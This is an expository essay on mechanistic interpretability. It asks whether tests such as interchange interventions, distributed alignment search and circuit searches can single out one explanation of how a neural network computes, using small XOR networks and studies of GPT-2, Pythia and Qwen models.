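IIA = (1/*N*) Σ [*L*(*b*, block ← *s*) = *H*(*b*, variable ← *s*)]

*L*(*b*, block ← *s*) is the network's output on the base after the block takes its values from the source, and *H*(*b*, variable ← *s*) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The square bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. With four bases, four sources and two hidden neurons, there are 32 possible swaps in network A. Algorithm A predicts all of them correctly, for an IIA of 100%. Algorithm B predicts 20, or 62.5%, whichever way its variables are matched to the neurons. But in eight of the swaps the base and source are identical, so any algorithm for XOR would be right. Algorithm B predicts 12 of the other 24 correctly, which is no better than chance.

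According to Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, an algorithm with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% is a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions performed. Interchange interventions use only values that some input produces, so passing them establishes a restricted version of constructive abstraction, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows formally. The result is also limited to the inputs chosen. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that, given a model that an algorithm correctly abstracts on one set of inputs, one can define another model that is identical on those inputs but breaks the abstraction on a single new one. A claim about a network's actual computation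 therefore has to specify the inputs it covers, just as a claim about its behaviour does.

### From decodable information to organisation

Many claims about mechanisms rest on weaker evidence than a swap. Hu and colleagues describe what each kind of evidence can support and what still has to be shown.

Researchers often start by decoding a variable from a network's activations. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In people, scientists can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models, too, encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. To show that a network uses the information, researchers must remove or change it and check whether later steps change as expected.

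Even then, an effect on the output shows only that a component matters. Switching off the second hidden neuron makes exactly one of the four outputs wrong in both networks, although the neuron computes AND in network A and *b* AND NOT *a* in network B. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component is supposed to perform and deriving predictions from it, including which quantities should stay the same. In the XOR case, we can identify the neuron's role by checking which input's output changes. It is (1, 1) in network A and (0, 1) in network B.

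Interventions on larger systems are harder to interpret because the rest of the system reacts to them. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's song at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. The sudden silencing upsets circuits further along, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself contributes. Similarly, when a researcher removes an attention head from a language model, later components partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input.

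After identifying the components' roles, researchers still have to find out how those roles depend on one another. Hu and colleagues treat this as a separate step because a list of parts and their functions does not determine how the parts fit together. For network A, the list would say that one neuron computes OR and another computes AND. To describe a mechanism for XOR, it must add that the output neuron subtracts the AND value from the OR value.

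### Pathways that open only under intervention

Trained networks rarely dedicate neurons to a single variable. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to answer "yes" when two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Researchers could not align this algorithm's variables with any group of individual neurons, but they succeeded after rotating the axes of a hidden layer so that each new coordinate was a weighted sum of the old activations.

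Distributed alignment search trains the rotation until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates between inputs produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The search therefore optimises for success on the same kind of swap that later serves as evidence.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

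(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃ = *x*

The first unit varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. The third copies the input to the output. We can swap the component along the direction that mixes the first two units equally from a source of 5 into a base of 1. This sets the sum of the two units to the source's value, 5, and leaves their difference at 1, so they become 3 and 2. The hidden state is now (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces this output by activating the dormant unit, which no input does, while the third unit, which normally carries *x*, still holds the base's value of 1. Judging by the output alone, the mixed direction would appear to carry *x* through the network.

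Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and found a case of it in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on whether the repeated name comes first or second, and that the small neuron network in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Using distributed alignment search, Makelov and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in that layer's neurons that seemed to carry this information. Swapping it cut the model's preference for the correct name (the difference between its scores for the two names) by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later computation, the cut shrank to 13.5%. Swapping all of the layer's neurons at once slightly strengthened the preference.

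By contrast, swapping a direction in the residual stream at the same layer reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% without the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads cannot read. Makelov and colleagues also traced which earlier heads write to this direction, so they had evidence beyond the final output.

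Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test, because even the third unit in the three-unit network fails it. By their calculation, a swap from 5 into 1 along what remains of that unit gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect survives, compared with 40% for the supposedly illusory direction. These figures depend on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If one rescales it to length 1, as the standard formula for a swap requires, both directions keep their full effect. This is because the output depends only on 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, so removing the disconnected part leaves the same direction in both cases. With or without rescaling, the test cannot pick out the unit that does the copying in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues'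 conclusion, though not their arithmetic.

They also observed that there is more than one way to describe how the network copies its input. If we replace the first two axes with their sum and difference, the output becomes *x* − *x* + *x*. The mixed direction now carries *x*, and another direction cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that "dormant" depends on the choice of axes in this example. They reply that in a real transformer, a similar redescription would have to mix attention heads with neuron layers, which seem to do different jobs. They also think strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common. Their best evidence is that the search still found an effective direction in GPT-2 Small after they had replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, so training cannot have put that direction there.

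Wu and colleagues also disagreed with Makelov and colleagues about measurement. The swap in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues saw as a failure to find anything. They pointed out that a model's preference for the correct name can fall by half without changing its answer, for instance if the name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a large shift in preference from one of them is significant even if the answer stays the same.

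The two groups largely agree on the facts about GPT-2 Small. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, they reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the neurons of layer 8. The dispute does show that a successful swap can fall short of a how-actually explanation. The swap shows that one can control the output through a certain direction. Determining whether the network itself uses that direction on ordinary inputs requires evidence from unmodified runs, such as which earlier components write to it.

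### When every algorithm for a task fits

A rotation is a simple kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction allows more complex ones. Researchers who only consider rotations could also miss some of the ways models store information. For example, some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store the symbols in a way that no rotation can separate. But if we allow any map, the test no longer distinguishes between algorithms.

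Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this for maps that can transform each layer's activations in any reversible way. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions, there is a map under which the algorithm passes every interchange intervention. The conditions are:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
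- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer
- in every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer
- the network solves the task

The argument depends heavily on the second condition. If a layer's activations identify the input, they contain enough information to calculate anything an algorithm might compute from it. A complicated enough map can therefore do the calculation itself, making the result appear to be a variable of the network. The spare neurons hold the information needed for later steps. When a swap creates a new combination of values, the map can send it to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

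Networks A and B do not meet the second condition. Network A's hidden layer, for example, does not distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0), so no map can recover *a* AND NOT *b* from it. The small XOR networks are easy to tell apart because they discard information. Networks with real-valued activations usually preserve it. Sutter and colleagues prove that, rounding aside, a transformer with randomly drawn weights almost surely keeps different inputs distinct.

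Under the fifth condition, the theorem does not align an algorithm for AND with a network that computes XOR, because their outputs differ. But it does cover every algorithm for the behaviour that the network has room for. With unlimited maps, a large part of the family of mechanisms would therefore count as the network's actual computation, and the difference between how-actually and how-possibly explanations would mostly disappear.

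A map may exist in principle but be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from data. They used three kinds: one that left the neurons unchanged, one that rotated or reflected the axes, and a reversible neural network that could make non-linear changes.

Their first task was the one about relations between pairs, with lists of numbers in place of objects. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was almost perfectly accurate. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. With non-linear maps it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent evidence of where the network does the checking depended on using linear maps. The most complex map even reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights.

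For one algorithm, which copies the first list unchanged and then computes the answer in a single step, IIA stayed around 50% under all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small, since it reached over 99% on a training set of only 1,000 examples. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same hidden activations, so the activations still contained the information about the input.

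The second task used the sentences with two names and Pythia, a family of language models. The algorithm first determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then outputs the appropriate name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, and the alignment was perfect for models of all sizes before any training. Untrained models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's fifth condition. The alignment must therefore have come from computation in the map rather than in the model.

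Linear maps were more discriminating. On the 410-million-parameter model, their score rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the conclusion that linear maps reveal what the model really does. Linear maps may miss what a network encodes non-linearly, while powerful maps can find almost anything, and nobody has a principled way to choose a degree of complexity in between. Researchers had already met this problem with probes, small models that they train to decode a variable from a network's activations, and never settled how complex a probe should be.

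### Rocks, automata and networks

Long before anyone tried to interpret a language model, Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if computing only requires that a system's states can be mapped onto a program's, almost anything computes almost anything. A rock warming in the sun, for example, passes through a series of states. If we label the first with the first state of some program, the second with the second, and so on, the rock appears to run that program.

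David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such a mapping is not enough. On his account, the states of a computation have several components, and a physical system must have a separate part for each. The parts must affect one another so that the system follows the computation's rules for moving between states, and would still have followed them from other states. The labels on the rock don't meet this requirement because they cover only the states the rock actually went through.

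Causal abstraction is in the spirit of Chalmers's reply, since it requires separate variables and correct predictions under intervention. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's because it applies even to causal abstraction, their own account, and plausibly to all the earlier causal accounts.

They accept the consequence. On their definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some translation from a chosen class. They are inclined to allow any class, because every such translation is in principle a recipe for controlling the system. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

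One of their examples shows how odd a true claim can be. A circuit takes two pairs of inputs and must determine whether both pairs match or neither does. It checks the first pair but never uses the result, and instead computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. Under one translation, this circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results. But "setting" the first pair's result requires replacing the function that produces the final answer. By the standards of Hu and colleagues, the first pair's result can be decoded from the circuit, but the circuit does not use it.

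Geiger and colleagues think the missing requirement concerns generalisation. They doubt that we could ask for more than their definition provides if we only wanted to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs. But we have usually seen only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict what it will do on other inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child does this by checking each pair and comparing the results, they should also be able to handle pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. A network's algorithm supports such predictions only if new inputs produce the right values in the same variables. Geiger and colleagues expect this when the variables are "native" to how the system works, but not when they exist only through a contorted map.

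This is a sensible aim, but "native to how the system works" comes close to restating the question, since a definition of the actual computation was supposed to specify which variables are native. Geiger and colleagues give no general criterion, and they suspect the right restriction on maps will differ between brains and neural networks and from task to task.

One test is whether the map generalises. In most of their experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different sentences, but the same names could appear in both. When they repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely separate sets of names, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained model, even with complex maps. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map reasonably well. Testing on new names thus showed that the untrained model's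 map had merely been fitted to the old ones. It would not rule out a rival algorithm that also handles new names correctly. Restricting the maps does not rule out all such rivals either, since Méloux and colleagues found several incompatible algorithms that fit the same small network.

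## In networks small enough to search completely, how many explanations pass the tests?

Some networks are so small that a computer can check every candidate explanation of them. Méloux and colleagues used such networks to find out whether only one explanation passes the usual interpretability tests. They call an explanation identifiable under a set of tests if no other explanation passes them. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if different parameter settings always predict different data, so that enough data would reveal the true setting.

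Researchers who find a good circuit in a large model usually stop there, so they can't know how many other circuits would have done as well. They can count those circuits in a network small enough to search completely.

### Two search strategies

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for finding a mechanistic explanation. In "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what algorithm it runs. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then look for the parts of the network that hold its variables, as distributed alignment search does.

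To test both strategies, they trained small networks on logic gates such as XOR. For where-then-what, they ran every circuit on its own and kept the perfect ones, which reproduced the network's behaviour without error. They then listed each perfect circuit's interpretations, meaning the consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates.

A circuit can have many interpretations because trained neurons output real numbers, and someone has to decide which numbers count as 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if 0.5 counts as 1, and AND if 0.5 counts as 0. An interpretation is valid only if it is consistent with what the later neurons do.

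The what-then-where method started with an algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values. It scored each mapping by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures how often the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output when those neurons' activations are swapped for activations from another input. A perfect mapping predicts the result of every swap, and a minimal one includes no unnecessary neurons.

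One network trained on XOR had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. A search that started from two candidate algorithms found 159 perfect minimal mappings between them and the network. So more than one algorithm passed, and the same algorithm could pass in more than one place in the network.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 in the smallest networks in the study to 910,000 in the largest for where-then-what, and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. Training on several gates at once, which could have left less room for alternatives, did not make the explanations unique. In an extension to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the search found 3,209 circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*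 (2026) has since reported alternative neuron groups in pre-trained language models too.

Each extra neuron doubles the number of neuron subsets to try, so the number of passing explanations would probably grow with network size even if the tests were fairly strict. The 2% figure matters more because it concerns whether there is a single answer.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and three colleagues point out that these searches found incompatible explanations even for random networks. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. If a method finds mechanisms in networks that were never trained, then finding one in a trained network is weak evidence that the mechanism is really there.

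### Which explanations conflict?

The 85 circuits are not 85 rival explanations, because one network can run more than one algorithm at once. For example, we can build a network C with four hidden neurons, which compute OR, AND, *a* AND NOT *b*, and *b* AND NOT *a*. Its output neuron adds the first, third and fourth, subtracts the second, and gives 1 if the total exceeds 0.5. Network C computes XOR by running Algorithms A and B side by side.

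Now switch off every possible subset of the hidden neurons by setting them to 0. Of the 16 circuits that result, six compute XOR perfectly:

| Neurons kept | Total for (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| OR, AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *a* AND NOT *b*, *b* AND NOT *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR, AND, *a* AND NOT *b* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| OR, AND, *b* AND NOT *a* | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
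| AND, *a* AND NOT *b*, *b* AND NOT *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each three-neuron circuit contains one of the two-neuron circuits plus an unnecessary neuron. That leaves two minimal circuits, one for each algorithm, which share no hidden neurons.

Whether these two explanations conflict depends on what someone claims about them. Each identifies two neurons that are enough to compute XOR, but it would be wrong to say that the network computes XOR with either pair alone, because the output neuron uses all four. Under Méloux and colleagues' condition, the explanations are incompatible because they differ in both algorithm and location. That seems too strict for a case of redundancy, where each explanation is true of part of the network and is wrong only if presented as an explanation of the whole.

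Some conflicts between interpretations are also shallow. The neuron that gives 0, 0.5 and 1 counts how many inputs are on, and calling it OR or AND discards part of that count. A conflict is deeper when two explanations assign the same neurons roles that cannot both be right, as when someone claims that network A's second hidden neuron computes *b* AND NOT *a*. The total of 85 doesn't separate deep conflicts from nested circuits and spare copies. In language models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the competing circuits are interchangeable, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that they are not.

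### What running a circuit alone assumes

Running part of a network requires choosing values for the neurons left out. The table above sets them to 0, but researchers often use each neuron's average activation instead. In network C, the OR neuron averages 0.75 over the four inputs. If we give it that value in the last circuit in the table, the total for (0, 0) becomes 0.75 and the output is wrong. Whether the circuit passes therefore depends on a choice that has nothing to do with how the network works.

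Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter requirement that the circuit's output stay close to the model's for every set of values that an input in a stated range could produce in the missing parts. They use verification software to prove that this holds over a continuous range, where earlier methods only checked samples. They can also prove that a circuit matches the model throughout a region of inputs. In their experiments on image models, tiny changes to the input broke circuits that had passed sample-based tests.

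Only the complete network C meets the requirement on missing parts. If we keep only OR and AND, for example, and set the other two neurons to their values on (0, 1), the circuit outputs 1 for (0, 0).

Tests that intervene on part of a network need similar assumptions. *Position* (2026), which urges researchers to state them openly, lists three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, the swap does not trigger a dormant pathway, and the behavioural measure reflects the causal property the researchers care about. In Network C, neither minimal circuit satisfies the first assumption.

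### Noise, unfamiliar inputs and interventions

Stricter tests might rule out most of the surviving explanations. *Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of LessWrong posts, describes an attempt to do this. The researchers trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each and again found several perfect circuits, many of which did not contain one another.

They first compared the circuits using only inputs and outputs. When they added noise to the inputs, all the circuits started to disagree with the full network, but the leading candidates, numbered 34 and 44, disagreed with it to a similar extent. Off-distribution inputs such as (0, 10), for which the right answer is still 1, did not distinguish between them either.

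The network in that experiment had learned from noisy inputs. When the researchers trained another on almost noise-free inputs, the candidates differed more, but different candidates did best on different tests. Circuit 44 was more robust to noise than circuit 47, while circuit 47 did better on off-distribution inputs. Some circuits computed XOR more reliably under noise than the full network did, which is not clearly a merit, because an explanation ought to reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its successes.

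The next post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, describes what happened when the researchers changed neurons in the original network. When they changed a neuron inside the circuit within its normal range, circuit 34 predicted the effect on the full network slightly better than circuit 44. Most circuits passed at more extreme values, probably because the neurons' outputs level off there, so those tests were uninformative. Changing neurons outside the circuit had little effect within the normal range, but extreme values changed the full network's output in ways none of the circuits predicted.

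That last failure does not count against a circuit meant only to explain behaviour on the four ordinary inputs, because it involves activations that no input produces. It is more of a concern for someone who wants to rely on the circuit after a fault or an attack.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* treated each circuit as a single component and the rest of the network as its environment. It combined the component from a run on one input with the environment from a run on another. Several circuits scored perfectly on sufficiency (the circuit's activations restore the behaviour in a changed environment) and necessity (changing those activations destroys the behaviour). Circuit 34 had the single highest score on each of two other measures, completeness and independence, which measure the effect of replacing the environment.

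This result is odd because sufficiency and independence both concern the original circuit in a changed environment, and necessity and completeness both concern a changed circuit in the original environment. The scores presumably differ because the activations the researchers overwrite stay fixed while the network recomputes others. If so, circuit 34 leads because of a detail of the procedure, though that detail may be revealing.

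Even this lead did not produce a unique explanation. The researchers had been comparing sets of neurons, keeping as many of the connections between them as possible. When they compared different sets of connections among circuit 34's neurons, all the top variants tied. They have studied only the network's activations so far and plan to look at its weights next. The experiments cover too few trained networks to establish how often interventions help, but they show one case where stronger tests ruled out some candidates and still left more than one.

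### Simplicity as a tiebreaker

Scientists often choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Applying this rule to circuits removes unneeded parts, such as the third neuron in three of network C's circuits, but it leaves the two minimal circuits tied because they have the same number of neurons and connections. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits also remained in the original study after selecting for minimality.

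It is not even obvious what "minimal" should mean. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the options with a network that has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six nodes:

- *v*₁ = *x*₂
- *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁
- *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂
- *v*₆ = *x*₂ XOR *x*₂, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, as do *v*₄ and *v*₅, so the output is always *x*₂. Removing any one node from the circuit {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} breaks it, but removing *v*₂ and *v*₃ together leaves {*v*₁}, which still works. A search that removes one node at a time can therefore stop at the three-node circuit even though it isn't minimal. The circuit {*v*₂, *v*₄} fails if either or both nodes are removed, but it is still larger than {*v*₁}, the smallest working circuit.

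The smallest circuit may also describe the network poorly. In this example, flipping any one of the six nodes flips the output, but {*v*₁} omits five of them. It describes the easiest way to get *x*₂ from the network's parts, whereas the network combines all of them. Training is not guaranteed to remove such redundancy.

Simplicity can compete with other standards too. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, discusses the usual requirements that a circuit reproduce the behaviour, include everything relevant and contain nothing unnecessary. Researchers cannot always meet all three at once. It is reasonable to test or teach the simpler explanation first, but its simplicity is a weak reason to believe that the network uses it.

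### What would leave only one explanation?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formal definition of identifiability for explanations. Researchers first choose a set of candidate explanations, *E*, a distribution μ over questions about the network, and a measure *D* of how far one answer is from another. The questions can include what the network would do under an intervention. The error of an explanation *e* is then

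*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* from μ of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in *E* has the lowest error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in ways the researchers have agreed to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on the network, the candidate explanations and the questions. Interchange interventions are one choice of questions, and with them interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 minus the error.

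The paper's main example is simpler than XOR. A network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes *A* and *B*, and outputs *A* OR *B*. The candidates are the circuits {*A*, *B*}, {*A*}, {*B*} and the empty circuit, with any missing node set to 0. If the questions concern only ordinary outputs, the first three circuits have no error, so the task is not identifiable. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves {*A*} and {*B*} tied. Since swapping *A* and *B* leaves the network unchanged, no preference that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie.

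Interventions can distinguish the circuits {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*}. If *A* is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {*B*} doesn't include *A* and still predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 refutes {*A*} in the same way, which leaves {*A*, *B*} as the only circuit without error. Single-neuron interventions also refute every incomplete circuit in network C. For example, the circuit with just OR and AND predicts that switching off OR on input (0, 1) will change the output to 0, but the *b* AND NOT *a* neuron keeps it at 1.

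These proofs support the demand for stricter causal tests. If at least one candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. Adding candidates can enlarge it, however. The example allowed only four candidates, and it was clear in advance which interventions would separate them. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only on certain inputs, and finding the interventions that expose them is an open problem. Including some interventions in a test is not enough, since the 159 mappings had already passed a test based on interventions.

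The other way to get uniqueness is to assume more about the network. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, consider systems in which a few underlying factors carry all the influence between many low-level variables, such as neurons. If *A* is the table of which variables influence which, then

*A* = *Q* ◇ *R*ᵀ

*Q* records which variables feed each factor, *R* records which variables each factor feeds, and ◇ is matrix multiplication with OR in place of addition and AND in place of multiplication. Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors form a causal abstraction of the system. They also prove that, under an "anchor" assumption, one can recover the factors up to simple changes in how they are labelled or expressed. The assumption is roughly that each factor has some variables that influence no other factor and others that no other factor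 influences.

The researchers checked the theory on simulated systems with a known answer, and examined a network trained on arithmetic only qualitatively. The result is encouraging because it doesn't require guessing the algorithm beforehand. But its guarantee covers only networks with the right structure, and how many trained networks have that structure is an empirical question.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks run the same algorithm. They don't need to identify the algorithm, so they avoid searching for a single description. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test their approach, they hand-coded six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list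 and two relied on counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 network variants of each algorithm and compared the networks' internal representations. A score of 1 means that the comparison cannot tell the algorithms apart. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

So researchers can detect a difference between algorithms even when every network gives nearly the same outputs. For a trained network, though, they create variants by altering components outside the circuit. They must first identify those components, and there may be no unique way to do so.

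### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations need to be unique. They discuss accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Those who want uniqueness can adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several complementary kinds of test.

Some later work treats the whole set of surviving explanations as the result. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that searches for the family of minimal circuits instead of returning one of them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly holds that the evidence identifies a class of consistent explanations rather than a single true one. Reporting the whole set is more honest than publishing whichever circuit an algorithm found first, and researchers can still look for the how-actually explanation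 within it.

Accepting several explanations works as long as they give the same answer to the question at hand. Suppose an engineer wants network C to output 1 for (1, 1). The circuit with OR and AND correctly predicts that switching off the AND neuron will produce this output. The circuit with the two AND NOT neurons passed the same test on ordinary inputs, but it does not contain the AND neuron, so it predicts no change.

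## Do tests on language models single out one mechanism?

Ajay Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* counts 32,491 connections between GPT-2 Small's input, attention heads, neuron layers and output. Any subset of them could be a circuit, and the number of subsets has almost 9,800 digits. Researchers could check every candidate in networks trained on XOR, but they can't do so even in this small language model. Instead, they check every candidate in a small part of a model, or they repeat the search for a circuit, changing something each time, and compare the results.

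Two searches may return different circuits because the model contains several working routes to the same output. The circuits may also differ because the searches defined a circuit differently or sampled different inputs, so that chance affected which connections looked important. Only the first of these causes is a fact about the model's computation, and it doesn't force a choice between explanations. Network C runs Algorithms A and B side by side, so its how-actually explanation has to include both, and the same kind of explanation for a language model with two routes has to include both routes.

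### Every subset of twelve neurons

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire described an experiment on the language model Qwen3-32B. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain, but with 18 of its neurons removed it answered "Simba", the hero. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. The chosen neurons therefore mattered, but the experiment didn't show whether all 18 were necessary or whether removing a different set would have had the same effect.

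Ömer Yavuz investigated these questions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options in ten questions about capital cities. Yavuz looked for the neurons that, when set to 0, most reduced the model's margin (its score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one). Setting all 12 of the selected neurons to 0 cut the margin by 27%, while setting random neurons to 0 barely changed it. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the neurons' individual effects, and it was nearly the same on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence for a mechanism that recalls capitals.

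Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The activations were almost constant from one question to the next. The model's answers depend on these neurons, but there is no evidence that their signal contains information about a particular capital. The comparison with random neurons could not show this, because it only tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than most.

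The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer Scar. Yavuz asked the model who the main character was, and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from that run into a run on the full question. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba. The same procedure flipped the preference in 10 of 11 question chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B, while copying the activations of random neurons never flipped it.

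Flipping an answer rarely required the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Yavuz also found two subsets with no neuron in common that could each flip the answer for 3 of the 10 chains that the full group flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the Qwen results and the chains also differed in other ways.

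Simple arithmetic might explain the pattern, since the neurons' effects roughly add up in this study too. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so three separate groups can each do it. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must share at least two. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and only the margin differs. Disjoint subsets can therefore be parts of a single sum, so finding them does not show that the model has two separate ways of answering.

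The study is also small, with at most 11 chains per model and no model above 1.7 billion parameters. Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin substantially, so part of the effect was general disruption.

### Spare parts and self-repair

Some language models have backup components. The best-known case involves completing the sentences about Ann and Tom, a task researchers call indirect object identification (IOI). Kevin Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-2 Small uses attention heads they called Name Movers to copy the right name to the output. When they removed these heads, backup heads that had been largely inactive took over.

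In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they removed a whole attention layer, another made up for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might encourage a network to develop spares. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but incomplete compensation when individual attention heads are removed, in models of several sizes and families.

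*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of this repair in the IOI task to two heads that are not backups. These heads normally lower the scores of names that other heads are about to copy. Without the Name Movers, they attend less to the names, so they lower the correct name's score less. The backup heads instead attend more to the correct name and raise its score.

Self-repair complicates tests that remove components one at a time. A head can contribute heavily to the undamaged model's output and still look unimportant, because other heads compensate when it is removed. But that doesn't make the mechanism indeterminate. The Name Movers copy the name in normal runs, and other heads respond in particular ways if the Name Movers fail. A how-actually explanation that covers damage has to include both facts.

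Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue for a more radical kind of redundancy, in which several separate circuits for a task are active at once in the undamaged model. They searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs IOI when every other connection is set to 0, then searched again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections. The two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, which is 4.1% of the distinct connections across both circuits. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. When the team repeated the search 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

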